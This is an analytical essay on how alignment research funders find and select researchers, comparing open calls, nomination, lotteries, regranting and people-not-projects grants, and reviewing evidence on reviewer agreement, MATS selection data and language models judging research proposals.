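# Nomination, open calls, lotteries and regranting as ways to select alignment researchers

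## What alignment funders select for, and the parts of a selection method

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and to prevent harm from systems that do not. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the goal as AI that acts on human intentions without causing harm and stays under human oversight and control. The work draws on mathematics and computer science, and the institute also funds projects in economics and cognitive science.

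AI companies do part of alignment research. Much of the rest depends on grants and fellowships, and funders have far more candidates than places. The familiar way to choose is to invite applications and have reviewers judge them. Funders of other sciences have also tried asking well-placed people to nominate candidates in secret, drawing lots among good applications, funding a researcher instead of a project, and giving individuals budgets to grant as they see fit.

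### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and drawing in new people) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Not all of this funds alignment research in the strict sense. One award, to a new research organisation named Resolution, was $160 million.

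The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for a few rich donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund keeps up to date, SFF's main 2026 round recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. Moskovitz supplied $29.03 million of it. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026 and uses much the same procedure, expected to give about $45 million in its first round. Its funders also include Tallinn and Moskovitz.

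Small grants to individuals used to come mainly from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and August 2026. EA Funds, its parent organisation, then closed it and opened the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Manifund distributed $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale that year, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000, in biosecurity as well as AI safety.

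Governments and AI companies pay as well, sometimes together. AISI's Alignment Project awarded £27 million to 60 projects, with backing from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among others. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists the scheme as closed and a similar one as unlikely in 2026. Anthropic runs a fellowship of its own: four months of full-time research at $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, on the terms given in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. Applicants need no doctorate, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning, as USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) notes. MATS, an independent non-profit, pairs fellows with mentors from the companies and from research groups. For its summer 2026 programme 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, or 5.7 percent, by the count in MATS's *How many applicants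 made it to each stage?*

### What they look for

The published criteria overlap a good deal. AISI assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which former managers of the Long-Term Future Fund set up, wants a concrete account of how the work would reduce risk. It gives weight to past successes but will consider people new to the field who show promise in other ways, and it accepts a high chance of failure where success would matter a great deal. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* adds harm as a criterion, which most science funders can leave out. A venture investor usually loses a stake at worst, but a bad grant in this field might speed up AI progress or make a dangerous product look safe, so the fund tries to screen such work out.

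MATS used a formula to score applications to the experimental track of its summer 2026 programme. A language model graded each application against rubrics, with research skills counting for 50 percent of the total, technical execution for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent. MATS then multiplied the research-skills part by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the research groups they had applied to, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

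### The four steps

Every selection method has four steps. Sourcing determines whom the funder considers. Judging produces opinions or scores about those people and their plans. The final choice turns these into a list of awards, and the terms set what the winners get and how much they may change their plans afterwards.

The Alignment Project sourced proposals for its first round through an open call, which drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. To judge them, UK AISI picked 101 proposals, helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full versions to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty won funding of between £50,000 and £1 million each, on terms that also offered computing and advice from the institute's researchers.

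Sourcing gets less attention than judging and may well matter more. Of the thirteen funders in Manifund's table, only six take general applications, and those six expect to give about $142 million of the roughly $1.85 billion total in 2026. The figures are rough and count some money twice, and Coefficient Giving also takes applications in certain areas, but most of the money still sits with funders that look for grantees themselves. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, calls this active grantmaking, as opposed to passive grantmaking, which waits for proposals. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that its staff began recruiting founders because open requests had not brought good applications for many of the gaps they saw. EA Funds takes the opposite view, that accepting applications from anyone "finds projects nobody thought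 to ask for". Each organisation is defending its own model, and neither reports how many good projects one method found and the other missed.

Judging applications is a separate step from choosing which to fund, and the same judgments can produce different awards depending on how they are combined. At the ARM Fund, one investigator scores an application from −5 to +5, other managers add their scores, and the average must clear a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. If the threshold is 2.5, an application with four scores of 3 passes, but one with two 5s, a 0 and a −1 averages 2.25 and fails, even though half its judges gave it the highest mark. SFF and Lightcone Commons use the S-Process instead. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* summarises this as a process in which evaluators rank projects by priority and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and in what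 proportion. A funder who relied mainly on one of the two judges who gave a 5 would probably fund the project that failed under averaging.

The table groups the methods by which step of an open call they change. In an open call, reviewers usually rank the applications and the funder pays for those above a funding line, which is a cutoff rank or score.

| Method | What it is | Step it changes |
|---|---|---|
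| Open call | A competition that anyone eligible may enter by sending an application | None (the baseline) |
| Nomination | Only people put forward by others are in the running; in the anonymous form the nominators' names stay secret | Sourcing |
| Partial lottery | Reviewers first sort the applications, then chance decides among some of them | The final choice |
| Regranting | A donor gives individuals, called regrantors, budgets to award largely at their own discretion | Who does the sourcing and judging |
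| People-not-projects grant | The funder judges the researcher, who is then free to choose and change the work | What reviewers judge, and the terms |

Because the methods act on different steps, a funder can combine them, as SFF already does. About 40 people, whom SFF calls Speculators, each hold a budget of roughly $400,000, and any one of them can approve a quick grant. That approval also guarantees the applicant a place in the next main round, where a panel judges the project again. The panel's verdict later raises or lowers the Speculator's budget (SFF, 2025). Speculators thus find many of the projects that the panel judges. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German investor launched in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, takes both applications and nominations and funds people rather than specific projects.

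A lottery would be just as easy to add. The $1 million grantmaking.ai round, hosted at Manifund, received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money. The organisers could have drawn lots among the 91 without changing how they took applications or reviewed them.

### Three tests and a cost

A method finds unconventional talent if it funds people whom credentials, contacts and past work would not have flagged, and their research then turns out well. Counting outsiders among the winners tests only the first condition. Better evidence compares the winners with the applicants, compares the applicants with everyone who might have applied, and follows the later work of both the winners and those who narrowly lost. People forget the second comparison, but it matters because better judging cannot reach people who never applied. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines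 might overlook, yet MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that people without any college education made up 2 percent of applicants in each of the four cohorts before summer 2026.

Success stories are weaker evidence than they look. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a $25,000 grant made in 2023 to Joseph Bloom, who had spent six months as an independent researcher and now leads work on model transparency at AISI. Manifund chose this case in hindsight as one of its best, so it shows that a regrantor can spot such a person early, but not how often regrantors do so or whether someone else would have funded him.

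Gaming is effort by candidates or their backers that raises the chance of selection without improving the research. Evidence on it includes cases of cheating, changes in behaviour once a rule becomes known, and gaps between scores on measures that are easy to inflate and measures that are not. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that some applicants cheated on MATS's test of research taste and scored high, but that mentors rarely ranked them. This is weak evidence that a second stage of review helps, though the figures leave out cheats whom nobody caught. Those who hand out the money can misuse a method too. Manifund lets regrantors fund their own projects, subject to closer scrutiny, and publishes each grant with the regrantor's reasons.

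Consensus filtering occurs when candidates whom some judges rate highly lose out because other judges object or are indifferent, as in the ARM Fund's arithmetic above. Measuring this requires individual scores as well as averages, and a record of how contested proposals did when a funder backed them anyway. Having many funders helps only if they think independently. Five of the fifteen evaluators confirmed for Lightcone Commons also appear on SFF's 2025 list of Speculators, so some of the same people may judge both applications from the same candidate. A single grantmaker can also cause this loss. EA Funds observes that grantmakers rarely have deep knowledge of an area without many years in it, which makes it hard to build conviction in promising ideas that are overlooked or "low status". A grantmaker in that position is likely to fall back on what the field already thinks.

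A fourth consideration is the time a method takes for both applicants and selectors. BlueDot's shortest form takes about 15 minutes. MATS estimated that the first stage of its autumn 2026 application would take one to two hours. At that rate, the 2,203 people who applied for the summer would together have spent between 17 and 35 hours for every offer made, before any test or interview.

Reviewers' time is scarcer still. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that 30 to 60 people in the world work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, and described plausible proposals that Coefficient Giving rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to look at them properly. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's recruitment post questioned the shortage, pointing out that SFF hires temporary recommenders who investigate for a month or two and move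 millions of dollars. The reply was that SFF does little besides respond to applications, whereas finding a gap and then a founder to fill it takes far more staff time. If so, the amount of reviewer time a funder needs depends heavily on how it finds projects.

### One candidate, five methods

Ruta, an invented candidate, is a land surveyor who taught herself machine learning in the evenings. Surveyors check their work by measuring in a loop back to the starting point, where any error shows up as a gap. She thinks a similar check could expose hidden inconsistencies in a language model's reasoning. She has no degree in the field and no referee known to anyone in it.

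An open call at least lets her apply, but the judging then favours applicants who resemble earlier successes. Under the MATS formula for summer 2026, her experience would probably count as distant, which takes 40 percent off a part worth half the total, so she could score at most 80 out of 100. The current MATS form also asks for two references, though staff contact them only for some of the candidates who pass the first stage. Admission would give her the credentials and contacts whose absence makes it hard for her to get in. In an optional survey of MATS alumni, 30 respondents credited the programme with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference.

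She won't be considered under nomination unless a nominator happens to come across her work. If one does, her position improves immediately, because the nomination substitutes for the referee she lacks.

A partial lottery helps Ruta only if reviewers first put her in the group that goes into the draw. She then has the same chance as a rival with famous supervisors, and a reviewer who finds the surveying idea odd can no longer push her below the funding line.

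With a people-not-projects grant, she would have to convince funders to back her rather than her odd idea, and she has little to show them. The grant would help her later, if the loop check fails after three months. That is quite possible, since research results are so hard to predict, and she could then try something else without asking permission.

A regrant needs one regrantor's approval. Manifund had 13 regrantors in 2025, and Ruta could post her proposal on its site, where any of them might read it without an introduction. It might also go unread. Manifund concedes that networks, location and expertise limit what any grantmaker sees, and Ruta, a surveyor who has never met an alignment researcher, is outside most of those networks.

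## How well applications and reviews predict good research

An open call relies on reviewers to predict which applications will lead to good research. Reviewers may disagree so much that the result depends on who read which application, or they may agree on scores that poorly predict the quality of the later work. Most studies of these problems come from medical research, where funders have kept scores for decades. Alignment funders have published far less, but MATS's records on its applicants are unusually detailed.

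### How far reviewers agree

Graves and colleagues (2011) examined 2,705 applications for Australian health research grants, of which 620 won. They simulated new panels by repeatedly drawing at random from the panel members' actual scores, and checked which applications would have won each time. Of the 620 winners, 59 percent lost in some of the draws. Wang (2026) reviews this literature in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* and adds that only 9 percent of all applications won every time. Most winners therefore owed something to the choice of panel, but 59 percent is not the share of awards due to luck, because it counts a grant that lost one draw in fifty the same as one that lost half of them.

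Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had 43 reviewers assess 25 cancer research applications. Two scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for two different ones. However, the NIH had funded all 25 applications, some only after revision, so the reviewers were comparing only good proposals. They would presumably have agreed more if the pool had included weak ones.

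Discussion among reviewers helps less than one might hope. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), whom Wang cites, had two randomly formed panels score the same 65 proposals. The two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores before it. Discussion brings the members of a panel closer together, but different panels move in different directions. In another study Wang cites, discussion moved roughly one application in ten across the funding line, more often below it than above it.

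Disagreement between reviewers also limits how well scores can predict anything. If two reviewers' scores for the same application correlate at 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the averages from two panels of four such reviewers would correlate at 0.5, because averaging cancels part of the noise. A panel's average could then correlate with the true quality of the work at no more than about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. The real figure will be lower if the reviewers share blind spots, since averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone makes.

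### What the scores predict

Studies of prediction often report an AUC (area under the curve). For grants, this is the probability that a randomly chosen grant that succeeded had a better score than a randomly chosen one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Lauer and colleagues (2015) studied 6,873 grants that the heart and lung institute of the NIH had funded over thirty years. Reviewers' rankings separated the grants that produced at least one paper in the most-cited tenth from those that did not with an AUC of 0.52.

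Li and Agha (2015) reached a more favourable result in *Big names or big ideas*, a study of more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7 percent fewer publications, 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer high-impact publications. The pattern held after they accounted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution, so the reviews gave the funder information that a CV would not have.

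Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) replied in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. Using the same data, they looked only at the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the best 20 percent and found that scores barely distinguished productive grants from unproductive ones. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because even a weak relationship shows up clearly in a large sample, and restricting the sample to the best 20 percent weakens the relationship further. But a funder with money for only one application in ten has to choose within that group, so Fang and colleagues' question is the more useful one in practice.

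Both papers have a serious limitation called range restriction. A funder has scores for every applicant but sees research results only for those it funded, which makes the scores look less predictive than they are. Suppose that scores correlate at 0.4 with later quality across all applicants, and that a funder takes the top tenth by score. The winners' scores vary much less than those of the whole pool, so the correlation among winners falls to about 0.18.

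According to Wang's summary, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) give two more reasons not to treat correlations among funded grants as a test of predictive validity, the correlation between the score at selection and the quality of the later research. Funders sometimes back an application that scored below the cutoff, but they choose it for a reason, so it doesn't represent the other applications below the cutoff. Funders also often renegotiate a project after review, so the work reviewers scored may differ from the work researchers did.

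To settle the matter, we would need to know how rejected applications would have turned out. The US stimulus law of 2009 came close to making this possible. It briefly gave the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute extra money, which the institute used to fund 165 grants that its ranking would otherwise have ruled out. Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared these with 458 grants that had met the funding line. The lower-ranked projects were shorter and cheaper, and their citation impact per million dollars showed no clear difference. This is some evidence against a sharp drop in quality at the funding line. However, the institute still didn't fund the lowest-ranked applications, so the study can't show how those would have turned out, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that the two groups were equal.

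Conferences provide clearer evidence because rejected papers usually appear somewhere anyway. Wang followed 10,625 submissions that a leading machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, and tested what would have happened if the conference had accepted more of them. For every number of extra places Wang tried, the rejected papers with the highest average scores received more citations over a two-year window than a random selection of rejected papers would have. So reviewers' scores help predict citations even among rejected papers. However, a finished paper is easier to review than a plan, and Wang could trace later citations for only about 70 percent of the papers.

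### The applicants to MATS

The closest thing to a validity study in alignment is a set of 31 analyses of how MATS chose its fellows, dated 10 May 2026. The overview, MATS (2026), uses application data from five cohorts, mentors' ratings, an alumni survey and alumni publications.

The analyses are unsigned and sit on a different website from MATS's own, but they probably come from MATS or someone working closely with it. They use internal application records, and one credits a labelling step to "Sanyu", the first name of the manager who runs the fellowship's applications, according to the MATS staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar*. They also briefly mention a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, and this suggests that an AI did some of the work. At least one conclusion does not match the numbers beside it, as explained below in the account of mentors' ratings.

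For summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum, then graded the rest against the rubrics behind MATS's combined score. About 600 went forward to the streams, research groups led by one or more mentors, which reviewed and ranked their own applicants. In earlier cohorts the streams did nearly all of the screening and grading too, although the cohort just before had added some central review.

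The combined score predicted fairly well whom the streams would want. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives an AUC of 0.82 for the experimental track as a whole. Of the applicants in the lowest fifth by score, 0.9 percent ended up on some stream's list, against 28.7 percent in the highest fifth. Part of this is circular, since MATS used the score to decide who reached the streams at all, and nobody could be ranked without getting there. Among those who did, the AUC was 0.68. A separate test of research taste did about as well as the combined score on the applicants who took both, with an AUC of 0.63 against 0.62 in MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*

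A mentor's interest in an applicant doesn't show that the applicant will do good research, and MATS had no ratings yet for the fellows whom the language model had helped to choose. Its one outside check was a five-hour engineering test for a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, by MATS, reports a correlation of 0.05 between the combined score and the test results of the 87 applicants who completed it, with a 95 percent interval from −0.17 to 0.26. This is compatible with no relation or a modest one. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction affects this result too.

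#### Coding scores and mentors' ratings

For earlier cohorts, MATS could also compare application data with mentors' ratings of fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the programme's mission. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a commercial coding test that applicants took. Applicants with high scores were much more likely to get in, but among those admitted, mentors did not rate high scorers more highly. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses all the information available at the time of application: the coding score, education, listed skills and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores.

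| Cohort | Coding score and admission (AUC) | Coding score and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Variation in ratings explained by all application data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 (499 applicants) | −0.11 (57 fellows) | 8% (57 fellows) |
| 8 | 0.70 (894 applicants) | −0.18 (70 fellows) | 34% (67 fellows) |
| 9 | 0.78 (924 applicants) | 0.02 (71 fellows) | 26% (55 fellows) |

MATS concludes that application data explain less than 25 percent of the variation in ratings, which is inconsistent with two of its three figures. But the figures are too high, because a statistical model with many inputs and few people will fit some noise by accident. The models for cohorts 8 and 9 seem to have had about nine inputs each, and in groups of this size nine useless inputs would appear to explain 14 to 17 percent of the variation. The standard correction reduces the figures to roughly zero for cohort 7,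 24 percent for cohort 8 and 12 percent for cohort 9. The last two correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.35.

The improvement after cohort 7 may well be due to the reviewers. Cohort 7's data had no central review scores, while the later data included scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. If the reviewers were the reason, their judgement added information that test results and lists of skills didn't provide. This is only a guess, because there are just three cohorts and the data differ in each.

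The ratings are also an unreliable measure. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that a single factor accounts for 60 to 69 percent of the variation across the four qualities, so a mentor who likes a fellow tends to rate them higher on everything. In cohorts 7 and 8, mentors also rated fellows whom their own streams had picked. Publications are less subjective, but MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* covers just 21 to 87 fellows per cohort, and the latest cohort had had about six months to publish. Its AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 are inflated because each model was tested on the same people used to build it.

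#### References and AI-written text

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation raised the chance that a stream would rank an applicant from 7.2 to 19.6 percent. In cohort 9, fellows with such a referee also got slightly higher ratings from mentors, 7.65 out of 10 against 7.31. But MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that, among 59 fellows, adding the reference to the reviewers' scores did not improve the prediction of mentor ratings, to three decimal places. Reviewers had apparently already taken account of whatever the reference signalled.

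This matters for somebody like Ruta, who has no such referee. If a reference adds no information, counting it in an applicant's favour helps insiders without improving selection. But the sample is small and everyone in it had been admitted, so a weak referee effect could easily have gone unnoticed. MATS recommended showing the flag more prominently to the streams but not relying on it to predict performance.

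MATS also ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of 2,104 applicants (37 percent) had at least one answer flagged. On the question with the widest coverage, streams ranked 5.1 percent of the people whose answer Pangram flagged and 9.7 percent of those whose answer it classed as human. The overview calls this an implicit penalty. Reviewers may have marked flagged answers down, but people who let a chatbot write their answers may also have had less to say, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Pangram can also flag people who wrote their own text and used AI to correct the English. If reviewers do mark such people down, they penalize non-native speakers for something unrelated to their research, and an explicit policy on AI use would at least warn them.

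### Why a useful test can look useless

MATS concluded from the coding results that it should drop the test or give it less weight. The data don't support that conclusion, because range restriction could produce the same pattern even if the test works.

If one MATS fellow was an excellent programmer with a thin research record, another was a mediocre programmer with a superb one, and both did well, coding scores would seem unrelated to performance among fellows. Comparing them with mediocre programmers who had thin records would show the scores' value, but MATS turned those applicants down. Anyone admitted with a poor coding score must have had some other strength to make up for it, which probably helped them during the fellowship too.

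A rough estimate of the effect's size assumes that every variable follows a bell curve and that one test taker in ten gets in, which is close to the real share. An AUC of 0.75 then means that the coding score correlates at about 0.46 with whatever overall merit MATS was selecting on. If this overall judgement correlates at 0.5 with later performance, a coding test with a predictive validity of 0.19 among applicants would show zero correlation with performance among fellows. Nearly all of that drop would come from the trade-off between coding and other strengths, since coding scores would still vary about 90 percent as much among fellows as among applicants.

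There is slight evidence of such a trade-off. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for alignment with the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. This would be expected if strong coders were admitted with less commitment to AI safety than other fellows.

Even allowing for range restriction, the test is unlikely to be a strong predictor, though it could be mildly useful or worthless. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95 percent interval from −0.23 to 0.05. Under the same assumptions, this fits a true validity anywhere between zero and about 0.23. MATS has kept some form of coding assessment, and tells applicants for its winter 2027 programme to expect one of three to five hours if they reach the experimental track's work test. The only way to find out how useful a test is would be to admit a few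 people regardless of their score and see how they do.

### Judging safety proposals side by side

MATS selects people, whereas *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether experienced researchers agree about research plans. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote 135 proposals for experimental safety research, modelled on real ones from Anthropic's fellowship. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience then scored them. Each set of three proposals went to four of these researchers, who scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

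Before any discussion, another researcher agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. After discussion, the figure was 49 percent. It rose to 68 percent only for judgements that someone still held with strong confidence after talking, which made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. This resembles the result from the medical panels, where discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them.

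For their test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 clearest pairs, in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher on these pairs 77 percent of the time. A funder should not expect to do that well, because it must also decide on the many applications about which its reviewers are unsure.

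Recordings of the discussions show why people differed. In 23 percent of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 percent they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17 percent one of them had misread the proposal. A funder can reduce misreading by asking for clearer applications and giving reviewers more time. Different expectations about the facts are harder to resolve, because often nobody will know who was right until someone does the research.

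Two features of the study probably lowered agreement among the reviewers. All the proposals came from one model, which had already filtered out its weaker ideas, so the reviewers again saw a narrow range of quality. They also worked quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* estimated that each proposal got about ten minutes, including discussion, which matches the published schedule. A grantmaker can also look up earlier work, question the applicant and call a referee. Even so, an alignment funder that has one person skim each proposal has little reason to trust the resulting ranking.

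Models did worse than people. The best of those tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, well short of the 77 percent estimated for researchers. With so few pairs, guessing could score anywhere from about 40 to 60 percent. Every other model fell within that range, and small differences between models mean little. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48 percent at low effort to 60 percent at maximum effort. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions warned against this.

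The weakness seems specific to this kind of judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design experiments, see the results and try again. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. The model could tell from the experiments whether it was right. A grant application offers no such feedback, and a model asked to choose between two plans can only predict what people would think of them. For now, this is a reason to use language models as MATS did, to remove clearly unsuitable applicants, and have people choose among the rest.

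Nobody has yet carried out the proposals in the test and compared the results, so the test can measure only whether a model agrees with experienced researchers. Those researchers may agree with each other and still be wrong. A model that rejected a fashionable idea for a good reason would lose points.

### What better judging is worth

A formula from personnel psychology shows how much these correlations matter:

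expected quality gain = predictive validity × selection intensity × spread

The gain is the average quality of the people selected minus that of the whole pool. Spread is the standard deviation of quality among applicants. Selection intensity is how far the average selected applicant scores above the pool's mean, in standard deviations of the score. If scores follow a bell curve, it depends only on the acceptance rate. At 5 percent, close to MATS's rate, it is 2.06. Multiplying it by validity, the correlation between scores and quality, gives the gain in standard deviations of quality. The gain is 1.03 standard deviations if validity is 0.5 and 0.41 if validity is 0.2.

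Funders can also enlarge or improve the applicant pool. Attracting twice as many applicants of the same kind for the same number of places cuts the acceptance rate from 5 to 2.5 percent and raises the intensity to 2.34. That adds 0.06 standard deviations to the average winner at a validity of 0.2, and 0.14 at 0.5, but doubles the reading. Attracting better applicants does more. If the whole pool improves by 0.3 standard deviations and keeps its spread, the average winner improves by the same amount, however poor the reviewing. Achieving that gain through better reviewing at a 5 percent acceptance rate would require raising validity from 0.2 to about 0.35. The MATS and NIH evidence gives little reason to think that anyone knows how to do that reliably.

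MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts while the selection process changed. MATS infers that the applicant pool, rather than the rubric, probably limits the quality of fellows. The evidence for this is thin, because the share of fellows rated 8 or higher varied from 22 percent to 33, then 25, then 40. Mentors may also rate fellows relative to one another, which would keep the average steady even if everyone improved. A comment written on MATS's behalf, in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, states that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores have consistently increased. It also says that the acceptance rate fell from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025. That change nearly doubles the selection intensity, so at a validity of 0.3, fellows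 should have improved by about 0.3 standard deviations even if the pool and the reviewing stayed the same.

Weak review can reject most of the best applicants, which an average doesn't show. At a validity of 0.2, a funder that accepts 5 percent of applicants would turn down someone whose work would be three standard deviations above the pool's mean (roughly one person in 740) six times out of seven. Outreach that brings in a few brilliant outsiders therefore achieves little if they then face weak review, whereas improving the pool as a whole helps regardless.

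Research value may also be heavy-tailed, with a few projects accounting for much of the total. The last column of the table assumes an extreme but not absurd case in which the best 1 percent of applicants would produce 37 percent of the pool's total value. In that column, the logarithm of value follows a bell curve, and validity is the correlation between that logarithm and the score. All the figures assume an acceptance rate of 5 percent.

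| Predictive validity | Average gain, in standard deviations | Chance of accepting the three-standard-deviation applicant | Share of the pool's value that the funder captures if value is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.35 | 0.72 | 26% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 43% | 26% |

In this case, a funder that chose at random from all applicants would capture 5 percent of the value, and even weak review would double that. But with a review validity of 0.5, which is optimistic given the evidence from MATS, the funder would still lose about three quarters of the value by rejecting the people who would have produced it. Most of that loss would come from a few exceptional projects.

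Heavy tails also make the evidence harder to interpret. A mentor's rating stops at 10, so a fellow who founds a new line of research can look only slightly better than one who had a good summer. A correlation based on such ratings mostly reflects how well reviewers tell weak fellows from decent ones, and reviewers who are good at that could still be poor at spotting the few people who matter most. Li and Agha found that NIH scores predicted high-impact papers better than they predicted the number of papers, which is mildly encouraging, but Lauer's AUC of 0.52 for highly cited work is barely better than chance. Nobody has the data to tell how well reviewers spot exceptional alignment researchers, because yearly cohorts number in the dozens and an exceptional result might take years to recognise.

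## Open calls

An open call can miss good people in several ways besides weak judgement by reviewers. Some never hear of the call, and others give up on the form. Many of the rest are rejected at a first reading, before any expert panel meets.

### The Alignment Project, stage by stage

The UK's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million, and new partners later raised this to £27 million. In the first stage, the institute kept 101 of more than 800 applications. The relevance criterion excludes projects unrelated to alignment, but it can also exclude good ones whose applicants don't know how alignment researchers describe their problems.

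The feasibility and team capability criteria put newcomers at an even greater disadvantage. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two hypothetical proposals. One researcher wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, for which there is no dataset or agreed measure of success. Another wants to study a widely used English system and already has data and early results. A panel could reasonably rate the English project more feasible every time, so the lack of earlier work on the smaller language would keep it poorly studied. Ruta's loop check, which nobody has tried, would be at the same disadvantage against a proposal for another experiment with an established method.

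Staff then helped the shortlisted applicants, including with their theory of change, the account of how their research would end up making AI safer. This should help newcomers by making the final comparison depend less on experience with grant applications. But seven in eight applicants were already out of the running, so anyone who needed help explaining why an odd idea mattered had to get through the first stage without it.

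In the last stage, 60 of the 101 applicants succeeded. About 94 percent of all rejections had happened earlier, so UK AISI would learn more about the good work it had missed by rereading a random sample of the 700 early rejections than by studying the 41 late ones.

The applications came from 42 countries and the awards went to 8, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This drop is hard to interpret without knowing how many applications each country sent. If five countries sent 90 percent of them and the other 37 shared the rest equally, 60 winners drawn at random would come from about eleven countries, give or take two, so eight would not be very surprising. If applications were spread more evenly, eight would be low, and differences in application quality or reviewers' preferences would have to explain it.

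UK AISI chose three projects to illustrate the range of the awards. They belong to economists at Yale and MIT, to two Stanford scientists, and to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the project's advisory board. Three showcase grants can't represent all sixty, but they suggest that a call can bring people into alignment from other fields while doing little for someone like Ruta, who has no standing in any research field.

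### An earlier call from an AI company

In late 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. The call, which has since closed, was unusually friendly to newcomers and required no experience in alignment. Academic labs, non-profits and individuals could ask for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. OpenAI promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

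OpenAI advised applicants to keep the main application short, concrete and clear, and allowed one person to take part in several applications. Telling everyone which style is wanted reduces insiders' advantage. A quick decision helps people who can't put other plans on hold, though it leaves reviewers less time to understand an unfamiliar idea. OpenAI's pages on the call give no totals for applications or awards. At the advertised grant sizes, $10 million would cover between 5 and 100 grants. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both leaders left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

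### How competition uses up the value of the awards

The time researchers spend writing applications mostly comes out of their research time. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, cite a survey in which faculty at top US universities spent 19 percent of their available research time preparing proposals. They then develop a mathematical model of how much effort applicants will choose to put in.

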